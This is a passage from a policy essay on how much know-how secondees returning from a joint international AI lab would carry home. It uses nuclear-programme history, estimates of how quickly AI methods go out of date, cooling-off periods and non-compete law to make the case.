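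Khan's laboratory at Kahuta opened in July 1976 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1982, according to the Nuclear Museum. That first production came between six and seven years after his return. His staff later switched to a centrifuge adapted from a German design, which could spin twice as fast as their first model.

It is impossible to say how much of this depended on Khan's memory. The plans gave Pakistan's engineers dimensions and materials that nobody would reliably remember, and the list identified suppliers. Pakistani buyers working under diplomatic cover then obtained equipment from hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries. Khan's experience presumably helped him interpret the plans and judge what the suppliers sent. But an engineer with the same experience and no papers would have found it much harder to start, so the case is mainly evidence about the theft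 of files. Better access controls, or a manager who listened to Veerman, might have prevented much of the loss.

Pakistanis also disagree about who deserves the credit. Khan's laboratory competed with the country's atomic energy commission, and Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass* (2012) warns that members of each have played up their own successes and played down the other's. The government keeps its archives closed, so historians can't easily settle the matter.

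Pakistan also had outside help with the bomb itself. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a warhead that had already worked in a test. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master implosion, and one American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* concludes that the design did little to speed up the programme, although it relies on press reports.

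*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the centrifuge's spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A joint AI lab would have the same problem if a member shared what its returnees knew with a country outside the coalition. The three countries that received the centrifuge didn't benefit equally, however. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

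### The argument that bombs depend on tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi used these histories to test whether explicit knowledge is enough to build a nuclear weapon. If it is, a country with fissile material and detailed instructions could build a simple bomb without much trouble. If builders also need tacit knowledge, a country that can't learn it from experienced people has to recreate it. There is no reason to expect this to be easier the second time, and an attempted copy may differ from the original.

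Their first evidence was that physicists had badly underestimated the original task. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at the same instant.

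MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, whose computer programs ran to as many as a million lines. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up. A newcomer with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

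Every later nuclear weapons programme seems to have taken longer than the American original, including those that tried to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though limited sense, because anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

They acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests, although the minority who favoured a ban agreed that judgement was important. Most had worked on compact, highly efficient weapons, which leave less room for error than a large, crude bomb. As far as anyone knows, every later country's first test succeeded, which counts against the view that outsiders struggle without hands-on teaching.

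The record of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is ambiguous too. It opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a bomb, and its first two tests failed. One didn't even bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had chosen to try an unusual material instead of copying a proven design, so experienced designers might have failed as well.

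Iraq offers better evidence that a weapons program needs skilled people as well as documents and equipment. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid on its reactor was one reason, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the program's greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Its planned core was so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a small knock might have set it off.

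Tacit knowledge can also become unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories where a technician had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into machines that anybody can learn to use. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge will make a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. This is more convincing than the stronger idea of uninvention, because most of the countries in the record got the bomb.

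### Programmes that managed without returnees

In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to know whether a small country could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists at Livermore who knew nothing about nuclear weapons tried to do this. They began in a university library, and much of what they needed came from an American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. After three years of part-time work they submitted a design. A Livermore expert eventually told them it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

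Nautilus concludes that the real limit was fissile material, not know-how. The experiment supports this only for design. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they usually described it in writing and sent it through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result. A small country would have had to make the explosives and measure what happened. Nobody built the finished design, which took the three physicists roughly to the point where Penney began. He could describe a bomb within weeks of starting work, and his team then spent five years on crucibles, castings and circuits.

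R. Scott Kemp's work on centrifuges is a more serious challenge, because it concerns machines that countries built. Kemp studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He found that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every country could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports.

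An earlier study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, similarly found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive. But the country would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly.

These programmes still needed tacit knowledge, but their engineers could acquire it by trial and error, as Iran's did when they discovered the need for gloves. The task had also become easier, since good machine tools and trained engineers were much more common than in the 1950s. Kemp still considers managing a research programme hard, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. A returnee who had only done technical work might be little help with management.

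He also thinks technology controls still help somewhat to slow the spread of higher-performance centrifuges. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly found that judgement mattered most for weapons near the limit of what would work. Experienced people therefore seem to be most valuable for work on the most advanced technology. By the same reasoning, a researcher returning from a joint AI lab would add less to a programme training ordinary models than to one trying to match the best.

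### How much time returnees saved

So many nuclear programs had returnees that their effect is hard to isolate. Carrigan found that nearly every successful nuclear state sent some of its first scientists abroad for training and then brought them home, and that such states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one later ran the country's atomic energy board. Their training was mostly in peaceful technology. Western governments paid to keep former Soviet weapon scientists from emigrating to hostile countries, while Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

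But governments that want a bomb have a reason to send people abroad for training, so this pattern can't prove that the training made the difference. Kemp's interview gives some evidence that motive matters more. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuge technology themselves but never built weapons, and he thinks good relations with countries such as the United States help explain why most states that could build weapons haven't. This gives some support to Rose Hadshar's argument that belonging to a joint lab could remove a country's reason to build its own system.

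Britain would probably have built a bomb without its returnees, since France, the Soviet Union and China all did so without anyone from an earlier design team. The returnees likely saved Britain somewhere between nothing and a few years. China, the slowest programme in the table, took about four years longer than Britain, even though it was far poorer and lost its Soviet advisers in 1960. A saving of a year or two would fit the British record well, but ten years is hard to believe, because it would mean that Britain, whose physicists had led the early research, would have needed about fifteen years on its own.

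What staff brought home could also have saved France a year or two on reactors and plutonium. It probably had little effect on the date of the first test, because the government didn't commit itself until 1954 and a trained team can't save much time before its government decides.

Khan may have saved Pakistan more time. If Pakistan would have needed ten years to enrich uranium without him, his return saved three to four years. Nobody knows the true figure, and much of the saving came from the documents he brought. He also arrived when the barriers Kemp describes were only beginning to fall, so the same plans might have saved less time for a country that started ten years later.

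These estimates are for whole groups, except the one for Khan, who had stolen plans. They give no reason to think that one ordinary secondee, taking home only experience, would save a home AI programme years of work. A group that included somebody like Penney might save much more, especially if its other members had worked on the parts of the job he had not seen.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

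A lack of fissile material held back nuclear programmes more than a lack of chips would hold back many AI programmes. Building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford employed 45,000 people at its peak, and a country had no other use for most of what such a site produced. Returnees who could design a bomb still had to wait for the fissile material to make one. Advanced chips are scarce too, but companies buy them for ordinary business, and a country in a joint AI lab may already have a large data centre where its returnees could start work in their first week. Estimates based on nuclear history could therefore understate the savings for countries with plenty of compute.

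Nuclear weapons are also unusually hard to learn to build by trial and error. A full test destroys the device and any instruments close to it, and each test is expensive and politically sensitive. AI researchers can train a small model, see what went wrong and try again the next day. A home programme without returnees can recover much of the missing know-how this way, which makes returnees less valuable. The largest training runs are more like bomb tests, because a programme can afford only a few. For those runs, the judgement of somebody who has seen several fail would be more useful.

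Many of the British team's worst problems, such as molten plutonium and shrinking explosives, have no close equivalent in training a model. A home AI programme can copy software and ask AI agents for help, whereas the British had to train production workers to assemble firing circuits by hand. This suggests that an AI programme could catch up faster than a nuclear one, with or without returnees.

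Governments can learn that something is possible without any returnees. After 1945 every government knew that both types of bomb worked, so it could concentrate on one and avoid the cost of pursuing several approaches at once. The French government gained confidence from Britain's test in the same way. When a joint lab releases a model with a new ability, or even announces one, other programmes learn that the ability is achievable. Secondees could also tell them which approach had worked and which had failed, so they would add most while the lab was keeping its results secret.

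The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how fast the technology changes. Kemp notes that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while countries have become more capable. Penney could spend five years reproducing a bomb from 1945 and still have a weapon that any enemy would fear. If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, it falls 243-fold in five years. A home programme that took five years to reproduce the joint lab's model could not hope to take the lead with it, though any dangerous abilities the model had would be just as dangerous.

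## How long a cooling-off period would have to last

If AI methods go out of date quickly, a joint lab could protect them by making departing researchers wait before doing similar work elsewhere. This wait is called a cooling-off period, or garden leave if the lab keeps paying the researcher during it. By the time former secondees join a home programme, much of what they know should be out of date. But too long a wait wastes skilled people's time and discourages others from coming to the lab.

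### When a secret is no longer worth protecting

A cooling-off period has to last until the home programme would have found the lab's algorithmic secrets on its own. After that, sharing them no longer helps the programme.

Suppose the joint lab discovers a cheaper way to train models in January, and a home programme working alone would discover it in November. A secondee who goes home in May and starts work at once gives the programme the method six months early. A three-month cooling-off period would halve that saving, and a six-month period would remove it. In general:

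time saved = D − A − W

Here D is how much later than the lab the home programme would have found the method, A is the age of the secret when the secondee leaves, and W is the length of the wait. In the example, D is ten months and A is four. If the result is negative, the programme has already found the method and the returnee saves it no time.

The newest secrets need the longest wait. A secondee who learned of the January method on their last day would have to wait the full ten months. The lab could shorten this wait by moving secondees to other work for their last few months, so that they don't leave knowing a brand-new method.

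D also varies widely between secrets. Any competent team might find a better batch size within weeks, whereas an idea as important as the transformer could take years. The lessons of failed experiments may take longest, because companies rarely publish them. The joint lab can't look up D for its own secrets, since D depends on what home programmes are doing in private. The lab would have to guess, and then apply one rule to everybody.

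A one-year cooling-off period may delay a home programme little or not at all if the programme spends that year building its first large data centre. The wait also works only if the returnee shares no know-how during it. The laser builders Collins studied learned a good deal by telephone, so a few helpful answers to a former colleague could undo months of waiting.

### How far behind other developers are

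Nobody publishes figures for how long one AI developer takes to rediscover another's methods. The nearest public substitute is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American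 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of general ability, on which the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity it put the lag at six to seven months in October, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a range of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

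These lags measure when rivals match a leader's results, but rivals may learn the leader's methods much earlier or much later. If the lags were good estimates of D, a cooling-off period of three or four months would cover most training methods, and seven months would cover cybersecurity too.

One problem is that the count starts when a model is released, which is too late. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A secondee learns about a method when the lab invents it, perhaps five months before the lab releases a model that uses it. If a rival finds the same method and matches the model three months after its release, D is eight months.

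The rival may also have used a different method. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator She Zongming, describes a dispute over how Chinese companies have caught up. Critics attribute their progress to distillation of American models. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own work on network design and on how training adjusts the weights. The article points out that K3.1 Pro was better still, although American companies had tightened their defences against distillation before it appeared. Whichever side is right, Moonshot could have matched a closed model's scores without learning how its developer had trained it, so the developer's secrets might still be worth protecting.

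Anthropic acts as if its methods are worth protecting. It gave METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, unusual access to internal data on how AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thought rivals could still learn a lot from its internal records, even though they could test its released models themselves.

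The lag can also overestimate D. A developer that knows a method but has too few chips to use it at full scale will get its results late, even though a returnee could tell it nothing new. The open-weight developers in these comparisons are among the strongest companies behind the frontier, so a small national programme would probably need longer than Moonshot to find a given method by itself, although it can study whatever Moonshot publishes.

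Six months to a year therefore seems a more reasonable guess for D than three months, at least for a fairly strong home programme, though some secrets will last much longer.

### How fast the methods change

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A researcher returning from a year of garden leave would find models that could handle tasks 3.3 times as long at the older rate, or ten times as long at the newer one.

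The doubling time looks fairly solid as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Ordinary work may also be harder for models than the tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with those reported for real work inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If models still manage only short pieces of real research, a returnee's experience will stay useful for longer.

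METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant than time horizons, which measure what models can do and are only loosely related to how soon a training method goes out of date. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, and that AI doing research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released, so someone working inside the company would have seen it sooner than an outsider.

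Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if better software was the reason models improved twice as fast, the efficiency of methods must have been growing more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because efficiency is only one part of effective compute.

Suppose a secondee remembers all the lab's methods on the day they leave and learns nothing afterwards. If methods become four times as efficient each year, the rate Amodei gave in early 2025, the remembered methods will be half as efficient as the lab's newest ones after six months. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, this takes about 7.6 months. If the fourfold rate has since sped up by Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3, it takes only 2 to 2.4 months. This last range combines two rough estimates of different things, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

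### Why skill outlasts secrets

If a researcher's knowledge loses half its value every h months (its half-life), the share of its value left after a cooling-off period of t months is (1/2)^(t/h).

If a lab's secrets have a half-life of four months and a researcher's skill has a half-life of 24 months, then after a year 12.5 per cent of the secrets' value remains and about 71 per cent of the skill's. Nobody has measured either half-life. The four months is a round number within the range just calculated. The 24 months is an assumption, chosen because judgement probably lasts longer than a training recipe. An engineer who knows how much to trust a small trial, or when a rising loss is probably harmless, can apply that judgement to methods that didn't exist when they learned it.

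Other half-lives give very different results:

| Assumed half-life | Value left after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | Almost nothing |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 48 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

A one-year cooling-off period would remove most of the value of secrets with a half-life of four months or less. If the half-life is eight months, more than a third of the value would be left. Skill with a half-life of 24 months would take more than six and a half years to lose 90 per cent of its value, and no researcher would agree to wait that long.

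The effect of a cooling-off period depends on how much of a returning secondee's value lies in secrets and how much in skill. Suppose the two are worth the same on the day the secondee leaves, and that secrets lose half their value every 4 months and skill every 24 months. Waiting six months reduces the total to about 60 per cent of its original value, waiting a year to about 42 per cent, and waiting two years to 26 per cent. The second year removes less because, after the first, 85 per cent of the remaining value is skill, which declines very slowly.

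Skills could become outdated faster than this if AI agents take over the work. Someone whose main skill was dividing a model among thousands of chips by hand may find after a year that nobody needs it. But a half-life is a poor description of skill at choosing which experiments to run, which might become more valuable during the cooling-off period because agents would make good experiments easier to carry out.

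### What a year off would cost

The number of people in a cooling-off period at any time is the number who leave each year multiplied by the length of the period in years. The example lab of 1,000 staff sends home 100 secondees a year, so a paid one-year period would keep 100 people idle at any time, a third as many as the 300 secondees at work. A six-month period would keep 50 people idle, and a two-year period 200. If the rule also covered the other staff who leave each year, about 38 people, a one-year period could keep up to 138 idle. The number would be lower if the rule left out retirees, since there is little point in paying them not to work.

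The salaries would be a minor expense for a large lab. Paying 100 idle researchers an assumed €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the more than €10 billion a year that CFG thought a CERN for AI would need. The shortage of people matters more. A three-year secondment followed by a year off leaves the home employer without that person's AI development work for four years. If one member country supplied as large a share of secondees as India supplies of ITER's project associates, about 69 of the 100 idle researchers would come from that country.

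During the cooling-off period, the lab could let some departing researchers teach introductory courses, publish older work or write software for hospitals, as long as the new job didn't draw on recent training methods. They might also test models for their government, though the lab would have to decide which testing jobs were too close to the work it wanted to protect.

Researchers who sit out a year lose more than that year's output. They fall out of practice and miss the methods their colleagues are learning, in a field that changes a lot in a year. This loss protects the joint lab as much as it harms the researcher and the home programme. If the lab's members joined partly to train their own people, a cooling-off period would waste some of the training they had paid for.

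A cooling-off period would probably also make recruitment harder. An ambitious engineer with a company offer might refuse a secondment that ended with a year away from frontier work, even though some company non-competes last about as long. Home employers would have a reason to keep their best people and send the lab those they could spare for four years. The lab might then lose fewer secrets because its staff were weaker. Some secondees might also avoid the wait by trying to stay at the lab permanently, or by taking a job in a country where the lab couldn't enforce it.

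Given the assumed half-lives, there is a reasonable case for a cooling-off period of six months to a year, but a weak one for two years. The first six months remove about 40 per cent of the returnee's original value and leave 50 people idle. The next six remove another 18 per cent and leave another 50 idle, while the second year removes only 16 per cent and leaves a further 100 idle. If the half-life of secrets is eight months instead of four, the second year removes about 22 per cent, which strengthens the case for a longer wait. A lab that published nearly everything would have few secrets to protect and could do without a cooling-off period.

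### Why faster progress does not settle the matter

Faster progress seems to make the problem easier, because secrets lose their value sooner. If the half-life of that value falls from four months to two, a six-month wait leaves 12.5 per cent of it, as a twelve-month wait did before. The lab could halve the number of idle researchers without losing any protection.

If progress has doubled in speed, a home programme that gains one month from a returnee advances as far as it once would have in two months. A cooling-off period that ends a month early, or a returnee who starts answering questions a month too soon, therefore does twice as much damage as before. Each month of the lab's own lead is also worth more.

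A researcher likewise falls further behind during an absence as AI speeds up research. Cotra roughly estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and staff there informally estimate about twelvefold. Overall progress has sped up much less than tenfold because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Still, a researcher who spends six months without access to such tools misses far more experiments than one on leave would have missed two years ago, and will have more to learn on returning.

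In Forethought's more extreme scenario, methods improve 100,000-fold within a year, which by the same calculation gives them a half-life of about three weeks. A secondee who left near the start and had to wait a year could not use their knowledge until the episode was over, so a cooling-off period would protect the lab's lead very well. But a single returnee who ignored it for three weeks could double the efficiency of a home programme that would otherwise have stood still.

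A treaty that set the wait in months would be out of date whenever the pace of research changed. The lab could instead end each person's wait at an event, such as the public release of the next model after the last one they worked on. That would follow the pace better, but researchers would have to agree to a wait of unknown length, and a lab that delayed its releases would also delay their return to work.

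### German specialists in the Soviet Union

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union used something like a cooling-off period for the Germans who worked on its atomic programme. Some were volunteers or prisoners of war, and Soviet teams had deported many others from Germany. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet authorities released most of them only in 1954 and 1955, after giving them routine factory jobs for a few years so that their knowledge of the programme would become less current. The authorities could easily enforce this period because the Germans were still in the Soviet Union.

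The Soviet Union did not treat all its German atomic specialists the same way before sending them home. According to a CIA report, most of the prisoners of war went back to camps in 1949 to cool off before going home. In the autumn of 1952 the authorities brought most of the scientists together at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, and sent lower-grade technicians and a few scientists to Shcherbakov. The CIA thought that some others had stayed on secret projects. For scientists whose cooling off began with the move to Sukhumi, it would have lasted two or three years. The Soviet Union also held German rocket engineers on an island north-west of Moscow for more than six years, but the evidence of deliberate cooling off is clearer for the atomic specialists.

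Gernot Zippe, an Austrian centrifuge engineer, left the Soviet Union in 1956, a little later than most. According to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, the Soviet authorities did not let him take any notes or reports. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished to find how far behind Western centrifuge work was, and he decided to share what the group in the Soviet Union had learned. "I had it in my head", he recalled. He then went to the University of Virginia and rebuilt the Soviet machine under US government supervision.

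Zippe is a much better example than Khan of what a returning researcher can carry, because Khan took home plans and a list of suppliers, while Zippe had only memory and experience. Zippe's circumstances were also unusually favourable, since he had spent years on a single machine that was small enough for one engineer to understand, and had a willing government and a laboratory to help rebuild it. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) calls the Germans' role in the Soviet weapons programme controversial, but he told the reporter who wrote the Electricity Forum article that they had "revolutionized the whole uranium fuel industry".

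The wait failed the cooling-off test in this case because D was longer than the age of the design and the wait put together, so Zippe could still save American engineers time. American engineers had worked on centrifuges during the war, but technical problems had sidelined the project. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet programme had solved those problems with German help. More than a decade after the war, the West still lacked a comparable machine. The same wait may have worked well for other things the Germans knew, such as which factories were running and what their managers planned to build next, because that information went out of date by itself.

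By 1960 West Germany had the largest centrifuge programme known to American officials, and its work was not secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes how staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended making the technology secret, though they recognised that secrecy could now limit only the spread of the latest advances. They also wanted controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade, because a country that already knew how to build the basic machine would still need materials.

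AI methods age much faster than centrifuges do, so a joint lab could hope for better results from the same wait. It should still set the wait by how far behind the home programme is, and its own rate of progress is a poor guide to that. Zippe's knowledge was presumably ageing too, compared with what Soviet engineers learned after the Germans had stopped work, but it was still new to the Americans. A secondee returning to a programme three months behind would therefore wait about three months, and one returning to a programme two years behind might wait nearly two years.

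The least advanced members would then have to wait longest for trained people, though getting them was probably part of why they joined. A lab worried only about its lead could exempt these members' secondees, since a programme two years behind with few chips is unlikely to overtake it. If the lab worried mainly about others reaching a fixed dangerous ability, exempting them wouldn't be safe, because an old method might be all such a programme needed to get there.

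## Whether non-competes and secrecy duties bind staff who return to their own government

The Soviet authorities could make their German specialists wait because the Germans were still on Soviet soil. A joint lab that asked a returning secondee to stay out of frontier work for six months could rely only on a promise from someone who now lives under another government's laws and probably works for that government. Most of the law on such promises developed from disputes between private employers and fits secondees rather badly.

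### What each kind of restraint covers

A non-compete bars a person from working for a rival for a set time, whatever they know. A secrecy agreement lets them take the job but bars them from revealing the old employer's confidential information. Even without one, an employer can sue over trade secrets, asking a court to stop someone from using a secret or to award damages. Under a statutory ban, the state can punish people for taking certain jobs or passing on certain technology.

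How well any of these would protect a joint lab depends on whether anyone can detect a breach, which court would hear the case, who would be liable, and what a court could still do once the researcher's skill was in use.

A firm can fairly easily find out that a former employee has joined a rival, but it is very hard to find out what they told their new colleagues. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) gives this as a reason why firms want non-competes as well as secrecy agreements. A firm that stops a former employee from joining a competitor doesn't have to prove what the employee would have revealed.

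Secrecy law also does not cover much of what a secondee knows. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left an English poultry company and set up a competing business, using what he knew about its customers, delivery routes and prices. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because a former employee may use ordinary confidential knowledge that falls short of a trade secret. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let a federal judge block someone from taking a job, or attach conditions to the job merely because of what the person knows. A joint lab could therefore claim protection for an algorithmic secret, but not for an engineer's sense of how far to roll back a failing training run. Only a non-compete or a statutory ban on joining a home programme can keep that kind of skill out of it.

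The lab would often have to sue in the returnee's own country. Under Article 22 of the EU regulation on which courts hear civil cases, an employer can normally sue an employee only in the member state where the employee lives. If the lab were an international organisation, its staff might also have their own tribunal, as CERN's staff do in the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. But that tribunal hears staff complaints against their employers, so it gives an employer no obvious way to stop a former secondee from starting a job.

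| Restraint | Can others see a breach? | Which court? | Who answers for it? | What can a court do once the skill is in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | Usually, if the new job is public | A civil court, often where the researcher lives | The researcher | Order the researcher to stop work for any months that remain |
| Secrecy agreement | Rarely | The same | The researcher | Award damages and forbid further disclosure |
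| Trade-secret suit | If the researcher copied files; otherwise mostly by inference | A civil court with power over the defendant | The researcher and perhaps the new employer | Award damages and forbid use of the method, which is hard to check |
| Statutory ban | The job, usually; the disclosure, rarely | A criminal court in the state that passed the law | Usually the researcher | Fine or imprison the researcher |

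Researchers on secondment are still employed by their home employer, so a non-compete could forbid them to do the job they already have. The home employer would also have to sign the agreement and find them other work until the non-compete expires.

### Non-competes at AI companies

London-based Google DeepMind is the best-known user of non-competes among frontier AI companies. Some of its senior researchers have had to spend a year on paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended the practice as standard.

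DeepMind's non-competes have not stopped its staff from joining rivals. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data firm Zeki on people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Anthropic had hired 25 per cent of them, Meta 21 per cent and OpenAI 14 per cent, or three in five in total. The figures don't show how long they waited before starting. The non-competes may have delayed many of these moves, and some of the secrets the leavers knew may have gone out of date in the meantime.

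All three of those competitors have their headquarters in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids non-competes and any other contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, with a few exceptions. Californian courts have also refused to let companies avoid this rule by choosing another state's law in the contract. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes a 1998 case in which a California court refused to enforce a non-compete that an employee had signed with a Maryland firm before taking a job in California. Since 2024, section 16600.5 has applied the rule to contracts wherever and whenever the employee signed them.

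Michigan had refused to enforce non-competes since 1905. In March 1985 it passed a general antitrust law that repealed the old statute, apparently without anyone noticing that the statute also covered employment contracts. "We backed our way into it", a Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues, who used the change to measure how non-competes affect job mobility. Firms often have staff sign non-competes that no court will enforce, so many existing contracts probably became binding at once. The researchers used patents to track inventors between employers and compared Michigan with states that still refused enforcement. Mobility in Michigan fell relative to those states, most of all among inventors with skills specific to one firm and those in narrow technical fields. Both descriptions fit many people who train frontier models.

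In the later study, Marx and colleagues used the career histories of 540,780 inventors between 1975 and 2005 to track where Michigan's inventors went. After the change, inventors were 1.35 times as likely as before to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. In the comparison states the figure was 0.68, about half of Michigan's. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated most and whose work had the most influence. The researchers also met, by chance, an engineer from New York who had accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. When his old employer threatened to sue, the competitor moved the job to California.

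These ratios do not show how many people left, and patents record only some of the skilled people in a state. Still, the pattern is bad for a joint lab. Non-competes discouraged people from changing jobs, mostly without any lawsuit, but they also pushed the best people towards places that would not enforce them. Michigan's inventors had to leave home to reach such places, while a secondee whose own country does not enforce non-competes only has to return home as planned.

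English judges have distrusted non-compete clauses for six centuries. In the earliest recorded case, in 1414, a man tried to stop one of his former dyers from working in the same town for six months, and the judge threatened to jail him for it. Today an English court will enforce a restraint only if the employer shows that it is reasonable, according to the Law Gazette, though workers may obey an invalid clause because they fear being sued.

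The British government intends to change the law on non-competes. In 2025 a working paper from the Department for Business and Trade set out options, including a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary and a limit on how long the clauses can last. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation on 9 October, though McCafferty noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026) that nobody yet knew what it would contain. According to Ward-Brennan's *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (2026), the Budget confirmed the plan, and the government will publish details early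 in 2027.

The choice between these options would matter a good deal to a joint lab in Britain. The competition authority, the CMA, favours banning non-competes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Frontier researchers would presumably earn more than the threshold, so the lab could still use non-competes, but the three-month limit an earlier government proposed in 2023 would be shorter than the cooling-off period the lab needed. A treaty could exempt the lab, but its members would then be asking British judges to enforce, for a foreign-funded lab, non-competes that Parliament had just barred British companies from using.

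The United States has no national rule on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them in 2024, but courts blocked the rule and the agency removed it on 12 February 2026, according to Orrick (2026). Husch Blackwell explains that state law therefore decides whether a non-compete is enforceable. McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes* describes how the agency pursues individual employers through investigations and consent orders. A joint lab in the United States could choose a state that enforces non-competes, but it couldn't stop its American staff from moving to California.

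### Two cases from the chip industry

Chipmaking is a better test case than a move from DeepMind to Anthropic, because its engineers have taken valuable skills across borders and governments have cared about the result.

Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, left in February 2009 with a two-year non-compete and went to teach at Sungkyunkwan University, a Samsung-sponsored school in South Korea. He joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after the non-compete expired. TSMC sued him later that year, arguing that he had begun helping Samsung well before he joined.

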